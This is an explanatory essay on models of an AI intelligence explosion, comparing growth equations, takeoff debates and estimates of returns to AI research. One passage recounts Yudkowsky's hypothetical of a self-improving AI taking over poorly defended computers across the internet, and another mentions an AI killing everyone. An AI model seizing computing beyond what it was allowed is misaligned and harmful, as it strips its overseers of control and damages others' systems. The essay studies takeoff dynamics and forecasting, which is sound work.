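In August 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put most of these quantities into one model for Forethought. The model starts when AI automates all of AI research, which they define as the point when a company can run 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each of the same ability and thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of computing stays fixed after that. Research needs both thinking, which grows in proportion to software, and computing for experiments, which doesn't grow.

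The model advances one software doubling at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(q·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where q is the number of times the pace of research doubles when parallel labour doubles. The growth exponent is therefore 1 + q·(1 − 1/r). To represent the limits of software, the model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the ceiling.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
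|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the takeover | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from parallel labour, q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

With the median values, the growth exponent at the takeover is 1.05. Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and recorded how much progress fitted into the fastest stretch of each run. At least three years of progress fitted into one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years did in 18%, which they round to about 60% and 20%. For a four-month window, the shares were 41% and 12%.

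"Progress" here includes the contribution from growth in computing in recent years. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of that progress, so three years of progress in one year requires six years of software progress. That would happen if software moved six times as fast all year, with no acceleration. The model treats every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance of a speed-up of at least 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. Holding the initial speed-up constant therefore almost reproduces the headline results.

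Whether r is above 1 matters more in the shorter window. Three years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 18. The initial jump alone would be enough in 21% of cases, about half the share that reach this pace in the full model. Ten years of progress in four months requires acceleration. In the median case, though, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then the pace has risen by at most a third, much less than the eightfold jump at the start.

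Forethought's evidence for the eightfold jump is thin. Five AI researchers, asked how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, gave estimates from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts into 10 for software alone. When they estimated the gains source by source, the result was 28. A simple economic model gives 15, even though the amount of thinking rises 900-fold. Thirty times as many copies raise the pace only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same computing power, and thirty times the thinking speed raises it only 5.5-fold, because experiments don't run any faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all three figures, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before the takeover.

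They also ran a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They presume this is mostly because that version starts earlier, when r is higher and there is more room to improve.

### How far software can go

Limits on software are the least certain input. Forethought starts from human learning, which takes the brain roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime. The first AI able to take over research might need about 10^28 for its training, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a gain of four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

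Beyond that, Davidson and Houlden list reasons a brain is far from the best possible learner. It sees little data for its size, much of that data has nothing to do with the person's job, and signals travel slowly between its parts. They guess a range for each factor. The low ends multiply to 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14, but they cut the 14 to 10 because it looked extreme and some factors might overlap. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of recent progress.

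Readers objected that nothing in the paper rules out much larger numbers. Its range for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm is 3 to 30 times, and one critic asked why it was not 300 times or 3 million. The critic complained more broadly that so much formal modeling on top of guesses would lead people to overestimate the evidence. Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper went into estimating its inputs. But he agreed that the learning-algorithm estimate was especially ungrounded, and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations.

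When he raised the upper limit by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The objection therefore seriously weakens the ten-year figure but not the three-year figure, which depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The estimate of that speed-up is based on surveys of a handful of people.

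The paper warns "garbage in, garbage out" and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Its estimates assume a fixed amount of computing power, so they are too low if companies keep adding chips. They also assume smooth trends, with no new paradigm or sudden stall, so they probably understate the chance of extreme results in either direction. Forethought's most confident conclusion is that, without a major paradigm shift, progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as it has been.

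How long the acceleration lasts also depends on the path to the ceiling, as well as its height. In Forethought's model, the feedback weakens from the first doubling onwards as software approaches the limit. But Forethought concedes that r could instead stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, in which case the acceleration would last much longer.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions sometimes assume that only those limits would stop it. Even the best neural network might use its chips poorly compared with some other kind of algorithm, and the best silicon chip might be far from what physics allows. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. The explosion could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very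 different levels, and even an extremely fast one could end with a system that lacks data on much of what people do.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects exponential growth at human speed, then exponential growth at machine speed, then a plateau. On this path, the exponent p is above the threshold of 1 only while the rounds are getting shorter. It is 1 while people do the research, 1 again once the rounds reach their minimum length, and below 1 as A nears its ceiling.

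Progress would be fastest, in percentage terms, after the period above the threshold had ended, and more of the total improvement would probably happen then too. In the 19-month example with a floor of one month per doubling, six doublings happen during the accelerating phase, and the other 24 needed for a billion-fold improvement follow at a steady one a month. The growth rate follows an S-shaped path from human speed to machine speed, so the acceleration weakens before it stops. An observer who saw it weaken might conclude that the danger was passing, just as progress was reaching its highest speed.

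Ord's final warning applies even if progress does not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. At the starting rate used here, A would double every two weeks. Ord expects that faster progress would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Each new model could be a much bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A laboratory three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

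## Takeoff arguments that move between the two meanings

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length online about whether a single AI could improve itself so suddenly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, for these reasons:

1. Human brains have stayed the same while people used them to improve technology, and technology has grown roughly exponentially or somewhat faster.
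2. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking feeds its output back into the process that produced it. The interest on a fixed investment adds up along a straight line, y = m·t. If the investor reinvests the interest, the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, which is exponential.
3. If a whole chain of such processes feeds back on itself, progress should either peter out quickly or explode ("go FOOM"). A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a gap so narrow that he called it a keyhole.

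One reader objected that m can take any value, so there is no special value to act as a keyhole and no line between fast and slow. That is correct for the investor, whose savings can grow at 2% a year, 70% a year, or any rate in between. Here m corresponds to ln(k)/T in a chain reaction. The keyhole applies to the exponent p, because growth under dy/dt = m·y^p is exponential only if p is exactly 1, whatever the value of m. The investor's savings grow at a constant percentage rate, but the argument's conclusion is about loops whose growth rate changes as they grow.

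### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky had a better example for that conclusion. Suppose the designers of computer chips were programs running on those chips. If chip speed s depends only on the total years of thinking y that have gone into chips, then s = R(y) for some function R. Human designers do one year of thinking per calendar year, while the programs do s years, so for the programs dy/dt = s = R(y).

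The table compares four versions of R. In each, speed starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 46% a year. That rate matches Yudkowsky's version of Moore's law, in which computing speed doubles every 18 months.

| Chip speed rises in proportion to | Speed after two years, human designers | Speed after two years, designers running on the chips | Growth with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of total research | 1.7 | 1.9 | Linear |
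| Total research | 1.9 | 2.5 | Exponential |
| The square of total research | 2.1 | 3.5 | Infinite after 52 months |
| An exponential of total research | 2.5 | 13 | Infinite after 26 months |

The exponent r is the number of times speed doubles per doubling of cumulative research, so the first three rows have an r of 0.5, 1 and 2. The keyhole is r = 1. Yudkowsky thought Moore's law belonged in the bottom row, so he expected an explosion once the improving computers did the research.

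Feedback speeds up progress in every row, including the one with an r of 0.5, because the programs think faster than people as soon as s passes 1. Yudkowsky once wrote that with weak enough returns the version with feedback would be slower than the original, which never happens in this model. The model needs a ceiling to produce the "flatline" half of his choice. If chips could never be more than eight times as fast, human designers would reach that limit in four and a half years and the programs in 23 months, and progress would then stop in both cases.

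Yudkowsky's description of the bottom row has speed doubling after 18 months, then after 9 more, and so on, which adds up to 36 months instead of the 26 his equation gives. In that series the designers move to new chips only once per doubling, whereas in his equation they benefit from every improvement at once. He treated both as the same scenario. Even here, "flatline or FOOM" leaves out some possibilities, because it merges growth that becomes infinite with growth that is merely faster than exponential. Ord makes the same complaint about the standard models.

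### The keyhole of human timescales

Another critic asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely after admitting that no mathematics would predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. He then repeated his argument that, from a human point of view, an AI will either be so slow that it hardly moves or so fast that it explodes, because human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales.

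This is a keyhole for m after all. Doubling times between a month and ten years, which people might be able to follow, span about two orders of magnitude, whereas those between a second and a million years span more than 13. But the pace of AI research isn't a random draw from that wider range because, as the critic pointed out, people will do all the work on AI at first, perhaps for many years, and the AI will depend on the human economy for parts even after that. The pace therefore starts inside the keyhole. Yudkowsky's point has more force for where the pace ends up than for the first year or decade, and the critic had asked only about that early period.

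### More computing as more uranium

In the same argument, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can take the pile from subcritical to supercritical.

A bigger pile has a higher k because fewer neutrons escape. In the growth equation, extra computing raises the constant c but does not change p. Yudkowsky suggested that 10,000 times the computing might make such an AI ten times as fast. The fifty years would become five, which matters a great deal, but if p was below 1, it would stay below 1.

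Adding machines could move a loop across its threshold if improvements became obsolete. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 machine-hours to find and frees 1% of the AI's machines for 50 hours before becoming obsolete. With 1,000 machines, each improvement frees 500 machine-hours, enough for half of the next one, so k is 0.5. With 3,000 machines, k is 1.5. Improvements that fit only one model become obsolete when the developer replaces that model. Better algorithms mostly don't, so the comparison with uranium fails for them.

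### Hanson's loops that don't accelerate

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky used "recursive" in two ways. One meaning is that growth accelerates, and whether AI research would be recursive in that sense is an open question. The other is a loop in which each growing thing helps the next one grow. AI research is probably recursive in this sense, but some such loops don't accelerate growth.

Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. By adding a recursion he meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), so that the process depends on its own output instead of on time. He had already illustrated the idea with a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The bond raises his earning power, but only once. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow 4% a year for as long as he continued. Yudkowsky's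 test for a strong loop is whether a windfall would raise the friend's earnings in the long run.

The test distinguishes a one-off gain from a lasting loop. But the friend who reinvests passes it with a constant doubling time of 17 years, so the test doesn't answer Hanson's question about acceleration.

Yudkowsky also applied the test to Intel. He guessed that if its engineers used computers from ten years earlier or ten years later, chips would still double in speed every 17 to 19 months. A former Intel engineer disagreed about the effect on design work, which depends heavily on simulation, and said that with machines from ten years ahead each design cycle might run hundreds of times as fast. But the engineer added that the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and assumed, conservatively, that more computing would not speed that up. Better computers could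 therefore speed up design enormously while hardly accelerating Moore's law, which is the kind of loop Hanson had in mind.

### Three values of k, three different quantities

In 2013 Yudkowsky gave evidence for each of his three metaphorical values of k, but each piece of evidence concerns a different quantity.

| Position | Evidence for it | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, "intelligence fizzle" | Most interesting computing problems need exponentially more work for a linear gain | Returns to research effort, r |
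| k slightly above 1, "intelligence combustion" | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Growth exponent, p |
| Prompt k far above 1, "intelligence explosion" | An AI could rewrite its software or acquire more hardware without waiting for new chip factories | Generation time, T |

The argument for "combustion" is that growth has stayed exponential, so k must be about 1. This doesn't follow in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky gives a k of 1.0006 for Fermi's pile and about 2.3 for a nuclear explosion, and neutrons grow exponentially in both. Exponential growth shows that k is above 1 but not how far above. Slow growth doesn't show that k is close to 1 either, since an economy that grew 2.3-fold per century would grow only 0.8% a year.

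The inference works if k is the growth exponent p, because slower-than-exponential growth means p is below 1 and faster-than-exponential growth means p is above 1. But then "slightly above 1" is the wrong label for steady growth, since a p slightly above 1 eventually leads to a blowup.

Yudkowsky guarded against much of this. He said he was not arguing by analogy, and that his positions lie on a spectrum that compresses several dimensions that may be independent. He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. He thought economics a better guide than physics, because a pile doesn't push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI might work around an obstacle. None of his three arguments depends on the pile analogy, so a reader can ignore the labels and judge the evidence.

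He also cites human evolution as evidence for the explosion. He notes that it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison counts against a fizzle, but whether it supports an explosion depends on the unit used to measure ability. If equal periods added equal amounts of ability, research that followed the same pattern would belong in the second row of the table of chip designers, where growth is exponential. If they multiplied ability by the same factor, it would belong in the bottom row, where growth becomes infinite.

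### The almost-critical pile

The pile came up again in a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected merely very powerful AI to transform the world before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky asked whether there had been an almost-critical pile before the first critical one, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." He added that the Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% more slowly.

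"Critical" here means a level of A above which a system can do something it couldn't do before. A can cross such a level even if p is not above 1, since slow growth will get there eventually. Yudkowsky's examples support the view that smooth progress in technology can have sudden effects. Fermi's pile is an odd choice among them, because its output rose smoothly as his team approached and crossed the threshold.

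Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That condition differs from both thresholds. Suppose world output followed the growth equation with p = 2, starting from its present slow growth. After a doubling that took four years, the next would take two years, then one year, then six months. The four-year doubling would end before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though output would become infinite four years after the four-year doubling ended. For any p between 1 and 3, the takeoff would likewise count as slow and output would become infinite in a finite time.

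Christiano could therefore be right about a slow takeoff in a world with a finite-time blowup. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. In that world, p would never exceed 1 in economic data.

### A sceptic's toy model

Sceptics also move between the two meanings. In 2018 a theoretical computer scientist argued roughly as follows:

- The main reason to worry about superintelligence now is that an intelligence explosion might produce it suddenly.
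- Hardly anyone believes in a literal singularity, so "explosion" must be a metaphor for exponential growth.
- Exponential growth requires research without diminishing returns.
- Nearly all research has diminishing returns, so an explosion is unlikely.

In the model behind this argument, an AI's intelligence is a function f of the research R done so far, and research proceeds at a speed equal to that intelligence: dR/dt = f(R). If f(R) = R, intelligence grows exponentially. If f(R) is the square root of R, it grows linearly. If f(R) is the logarithm of R, intelligence is still below 17 after a million steps and takes about 370 billion steps to reach 30.

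The calculation is correct, but the argument depends on reading "explosion" as "exponential". One AI safety researcher replied that people in the field more commonly expect faster-than-exponential growth, and agreed with the sceptic that exponential growth is a knife-edge case. If f is R raised to any power above 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The sceptic also remarked that exponential growth of 1% a year is nothing like an explosion.

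The replies also disputed what counts as diminishing returns. Suppose the first breakthrough takes a month. If each breakthrough adds 10% of the *original* speed, the hundredth arrives after about two years, and speed doubles roughly every seven months. If each adds 10% of the *current* speed, infinitely many breakthroughs fit into 11 months. The toy model treats the first case as the most optimistic, with no diminishing returns. But clever tricks often improve efficiency by a percentage, which the researcher who made this point thought was more natural in theory and more common in practice.

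The toy model also leaves out investment. Suppose the AI's output pays for more computers, so that their number rises in proportion to R. If intelligence is the square root of R, research then proceeds at a speed proportional to R^1.5, and R reaches infinity in finite time. The same is true if intelligence is any other positive power of R. Building computers takes time, however, and the person who proposed this reply thought the takeoff might take years instead of weeks.

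A further reply didn't address f. Suppose machines do their share of research 1,000 times as fast as people, but people must still do 10% of the work. Research then goes about 10 times as fast as before. If people must do only 1%, it goes 91 times as fast, and if they need to do none, 1,000 times. The last bit of automation can therefore cause a large jump in pace whatever the returns to research are. This argument supports a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising after the jump.

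### Bostrom's fraction and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the problem into a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it further. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, reconstructs the argument that Bostrom built on this in ten steps. In outline:

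1. When AI reaches the human level, recalcitrance will probably fall or stay the same, while effort will rise because success attracts money and people.
2. The AI will therefore soon reach the *crossover*, the point beyond which most of the effort to improve it comes from the AI itself.
3. After that, effort will climb in line with the AI's own ability, and recalcitrance won't grow much.
4. Superintelligence will therefore follow within minutes to years.

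A loop can pass the crossover and still be subcritical, though the crossover is easy to mistake for a critical point. A pile with a k of 0.6 and a source of 100 neutrons per generation settles at 250 neutrons per generation, 150 of them from its own fissions. It is past its crossover even though its neutron level has stopped rising. At a steady level, the share that a loop supplies to itself equals k, so the loop passes the crossover when k passes 0.5.

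*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time. The 10% improvement leads to a 0.05% improvement, a factor of 0.005. If Google also drove its employees' cars, organised their thoughts and arranged their meals, and did all of this 10% better, the factor might approach 1.

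Step 4 also depends on a growth rate that step 3 doesn't establish. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, but the rate could be modest. One comment in the reading group similarly calls Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak because he doesn't say how much effort will grow or where the crossover lies.

Another participant asked why the relationship should be a fraction at all. Using a fraction makes research twice as fast whenever effort doubles, which is the same as setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.5 and recalcitrance constant, p would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the growth rate would fall from the start.

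### Is Moore's law evidence for or against?

To get faster-than-exponential growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from the equation dI/dt = I·(h + I), where h is a constant effort by people and the AI starts out contributing as much as they do. With the AI's help, intelligence becomes infinite in the 18 months that people alone would need for each doubling.

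Bostrom justified setting recalcitrance to 1/I by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months on roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, citing an economic study which found that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, so Bostrom's model would not even give exponential growth.

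That conclusion doesn't follow for chips. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per *unit* of improvement, whereas the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed per *doubling*. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. A doubling at the end therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell about 165,000-fold. Earlier in the paper, Thorstad separates relative growth from absolute growth, but here he treats a rise in relative difficulty as a rise in absolute difficulty.

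On these figures, cumulative research on chips has an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many rounds of self-improvement. Here they compounded to a factor of 18 over 21 doublings. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their number would have grown by a factor of three million over the same doublings.

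Thorstad's better argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. If each unit of intelligence requires a doubling of hardware, then the effort needed per unit really did rise 18-fold. Growth then slows if research effort rises in proportion to something like a chess rating, but a slowly rising rating makes no difference to the loop if effort rises with the number of researchers the hardware can run.

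The same paper also criticises Chalmers's evidence for his proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that Turing's design ability differed only a little from an average person's, yet the systems they could design differed enormously. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. It may show a multiplier above 1 for one round, but Chalmers needs the multiplier to stay at 1 or above for many. Thorstad also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

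### Weak and strong versions

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's takeoff model, and a co-author answer Thorstad and other critics by dividing the singularity hypothesis into weak and strong versions. They defend the strong growth assumptions with data on machine learning progress. They also argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and has much more forceful arguments for it.

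Dividing the hypothesis makes sense because some objections apply to more of it than others. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then declined slowly. Ideas getting harder to find would explain the decline but would not prevent the first few years of very fast progress. A bottleneck would limit the speedup from the first day. Thorstad's example is an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can be sped up and the rest can't. That algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast, and a laboratory is limited in the same way.

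In an online discussion of the reply, a critic questioned the assumption that twice the computing provides twice the researchers. The critic argued that copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement between different people. Davidson's co-author answered that hiring has its own diminishing returns, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, while copies of a talented engineer stay talented, and that the copies could also retrain and develop their own ideas. The dispute is about the growth exponent. If copies add less than new people would, effort rises more slowly than A, and r has to be further above 1 before growth accelerates.

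### A test for claims that AI will go critical

Three questions show which kind of growth a claim describes:

- What is multiplied? It could be the number of improvements, the capability level or the speed of research.
- Is the factor per round or per unit of time? Nobody can turn a factor per round into a speed without knowing how long a round takes.
- Do the rounds get shorter, and is there a length below which they can't go?

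Suppose a developer announces that each AI model brings a 20% improvement in building the next one. The first model takes six months to build. The announcement has at least three readings:

| What the 20% means | Months per model | Models finished in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is 20% more capable than the last, but takes as long to build | 6, 6, 6, 6 … | 6 |
| Each model makes the developers 20% faster than they were without AI | 6, 5, 5, 5 … | 7 |
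| Each model makes the developers 20% faster than the previous model did | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 … | infinitely many |

If no model could take less than a month to build, the last reading would give 15 models in three years.

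## What the estimates show about current AI research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, because in Jones's equation, if effort keeps growing at a steady rate, technology ends up growing r times as fast. For example, if the efficiency of some kind of program doubles every year while the number of people working on it doubles every two years, r is 2. It is hard to decide what counts as efficiency and what counts as effort, and reasonable-looking choices put r anywhere from about 0.1 to more than 5.

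### A chess program and four fields with one data point each

Much of the later work starts from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. The project tests proposed changes and estimates the Elo rating gain from each one it adopts. They converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. The conversion matters because Elo is roughly logarithmic, while the threshold at r = 1 applies only to a measure of useful work per unit of computing. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran.

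The estimate of r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a 13% chance that r is above 1.

They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a kind of optimisation) and SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. For each field they knew only the average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the researchers who published on the subject. They started from a vague prior for r and updated it on this one data point. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results rules out a value below 1. The team trusted their chess estimate most, and did not think their results were strong evidence for a software-only explosion.

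Software still looks unusually favourable compared with the US economy as a whole, for which an earlier study estimated r at about 0.32 and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25.

### Most of the ranges include 1

Later estimates are higher than the one for chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill published two of them in 2025, one for language models and one for computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, lists most of these estimates together.

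| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Four measures of efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These rows are not six independent pieces of evidence. Two of them rest on computer vision, and the last one uses it as well.

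Li and colleagues use GovAI's r of 1.39, from a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, only for illustration. According to 董's Chinese news report *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, GovAI cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research, so 1.39 is an ordinary value. The separate values of λ and β are less certain, because two steady growth rates determine only their ratio. If λ were 1, the maximum in Jones's theory, the same r would require a β of 0.72, and the blowup in the 19-month example would come after about 26 months.

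### What counts as research effort

Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, is a weighted average of four growth rates of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of staff at the leading laboratories. The paper also lists other measures of effort. Dividing the growth rate of each efficiency measure by that of each effort measure shows roughly how much the choice of measures affects r. The first column of numbers gives efficiency doublings per year, and the other three give the resulting r.

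| Measure of efficiency | Doublings a year | r, if effort is staff at leading labs | r, if effort includes computing for experiments | r, if effort is staff across the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test | 1.7 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 5.6 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 1.3 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
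| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The last column is high because research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, while the leading laboratories more than doubled theirs.

The bottom row comes from a team led by Hans Gundlach, which retrained old language-model designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the amount of computing. A software intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of computing, so some of the remaining gains might not be available to it. If so, the first three rows are too optimistic.

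The estimates also cover different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth since late 2022 and the falling cost of running models from April 2024 to November 2025, while the other three measures of efficiency cover roughly the decade from 2012.

Software growth also takes time to respond to a change in effort growth, so dividing the two rates gives r only once software has settled into its long-run pace. Laboratories started hiring much faster after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose r is 1, λ and β are both 0.5, and the growth rate of effort jumps from 0.2 to 0.86 a year. Three years later, software is growing at only about 0.45 a year, so dividing the current rates gives an r of 0.52. This lag makes r look too low, while the dependence on scale makes it look too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

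### Would more thinking help without more computing?

Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. In that case, software progress would slow if the stock of chips stopped growing, even with far more researchers.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how easily one input can replace another. If it is well above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra thinking achieves nothing on its own. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for AI research in 2025, and Tadepalli quotes both of their results. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would allow an explosion. It fell to −0.10, with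 a standard error of 0.18, when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would rule out an explosion.

So the same researchers found strong evidence for opposite answers to the same question, depending on how they defined one input. Ho and Whitfill argued that the existing data are too weak to settle the debate and that it needs experiments. They seem right, because staff and computing have grown together at the leading laboratories, which makes it hard to tell from past data what either would have achieved alone. A laboratory could find out by changing only one of them, for instance by halving the computing of some randomly chosen teams for a few months and measuring how much less progress they made than the other teams.

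### The smaller of two returns

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the simple model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into *efficiency* and *capability*. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on the research tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. People must do the remaining tasks, and research needs every kind of task.

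Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks people still do limit research output. Suppose AI does half of the tasks instantly and for free, so people can spend all their time on the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, research output rises at most about sixfold. If people do 10% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

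Capability alone fails for a different reason. When AI takes over more tasks on a fixed amount of computing, the same AI workforce is spread over more work, and only better efficiency enlarges that workforce.

Each half has its own returns:

- *Efficiency returns* are the doublings of AI's output per unit of computing for each doubling of cumulative research. This is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI.
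- *Capability returns* are the doublings of the human-set limit for each doubling of cumulative research.

Growth keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two is above 1. People always do some of the research in this model, but an explosion is still possible if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough.

To estimate the second number, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

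The 60% figure comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Including every task longer than an hour lowers the figure to 30% and reduces capability returns to about 1.4. If one also assumes that tasks can't make up for one another, the returns fall to about 0.5.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span noisy evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, more than all the other inputs together.

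Because 1.07 is close to 1, a regulator could rule out an explosion in this model by lowering the efficiency returns by about 6%. In the simple growth equation with β at 1, the same change would cut the first year's growth in A from about 7.2-fold to 6.3-fold. A policy could therefore move AI research below the threshold with little effect on growth over the following year.

The model has no term for the computing power that experiments use, although Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies that this is the bottleneck. It also treats AI judgement that surpasses that of the best human researchers as just another gain in efficiency.

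### Several fields that improve one another

AI software is not the only field that AI can speed up. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a network of sectors in which research in one helps research in others. If every sector follows Jones's equation, their condition, that the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, becomes a condition on a table of numbers. Here is an invented one for software and computing:

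| | Leads to further doublings of software | Leads to further doublings of computing |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling of software | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| One doubling of computing | 0.6 | 0 |

Two doublings of software lead to 1.4 more doublings of software and one of computing, and one doubling of computing leads to 0.6 more of software. Together, they produce two doublings of software and one of computing, the same mixture as before. The factor by which such a mixture grows from round to round is the table's largest *eigenvalue*, which is 1 here. If each software doubling led to 0.6 doublings of computing instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue would be 1.04, and the network's growth would reach infinity at a finite date even though software on its own has an r of only 0.7.

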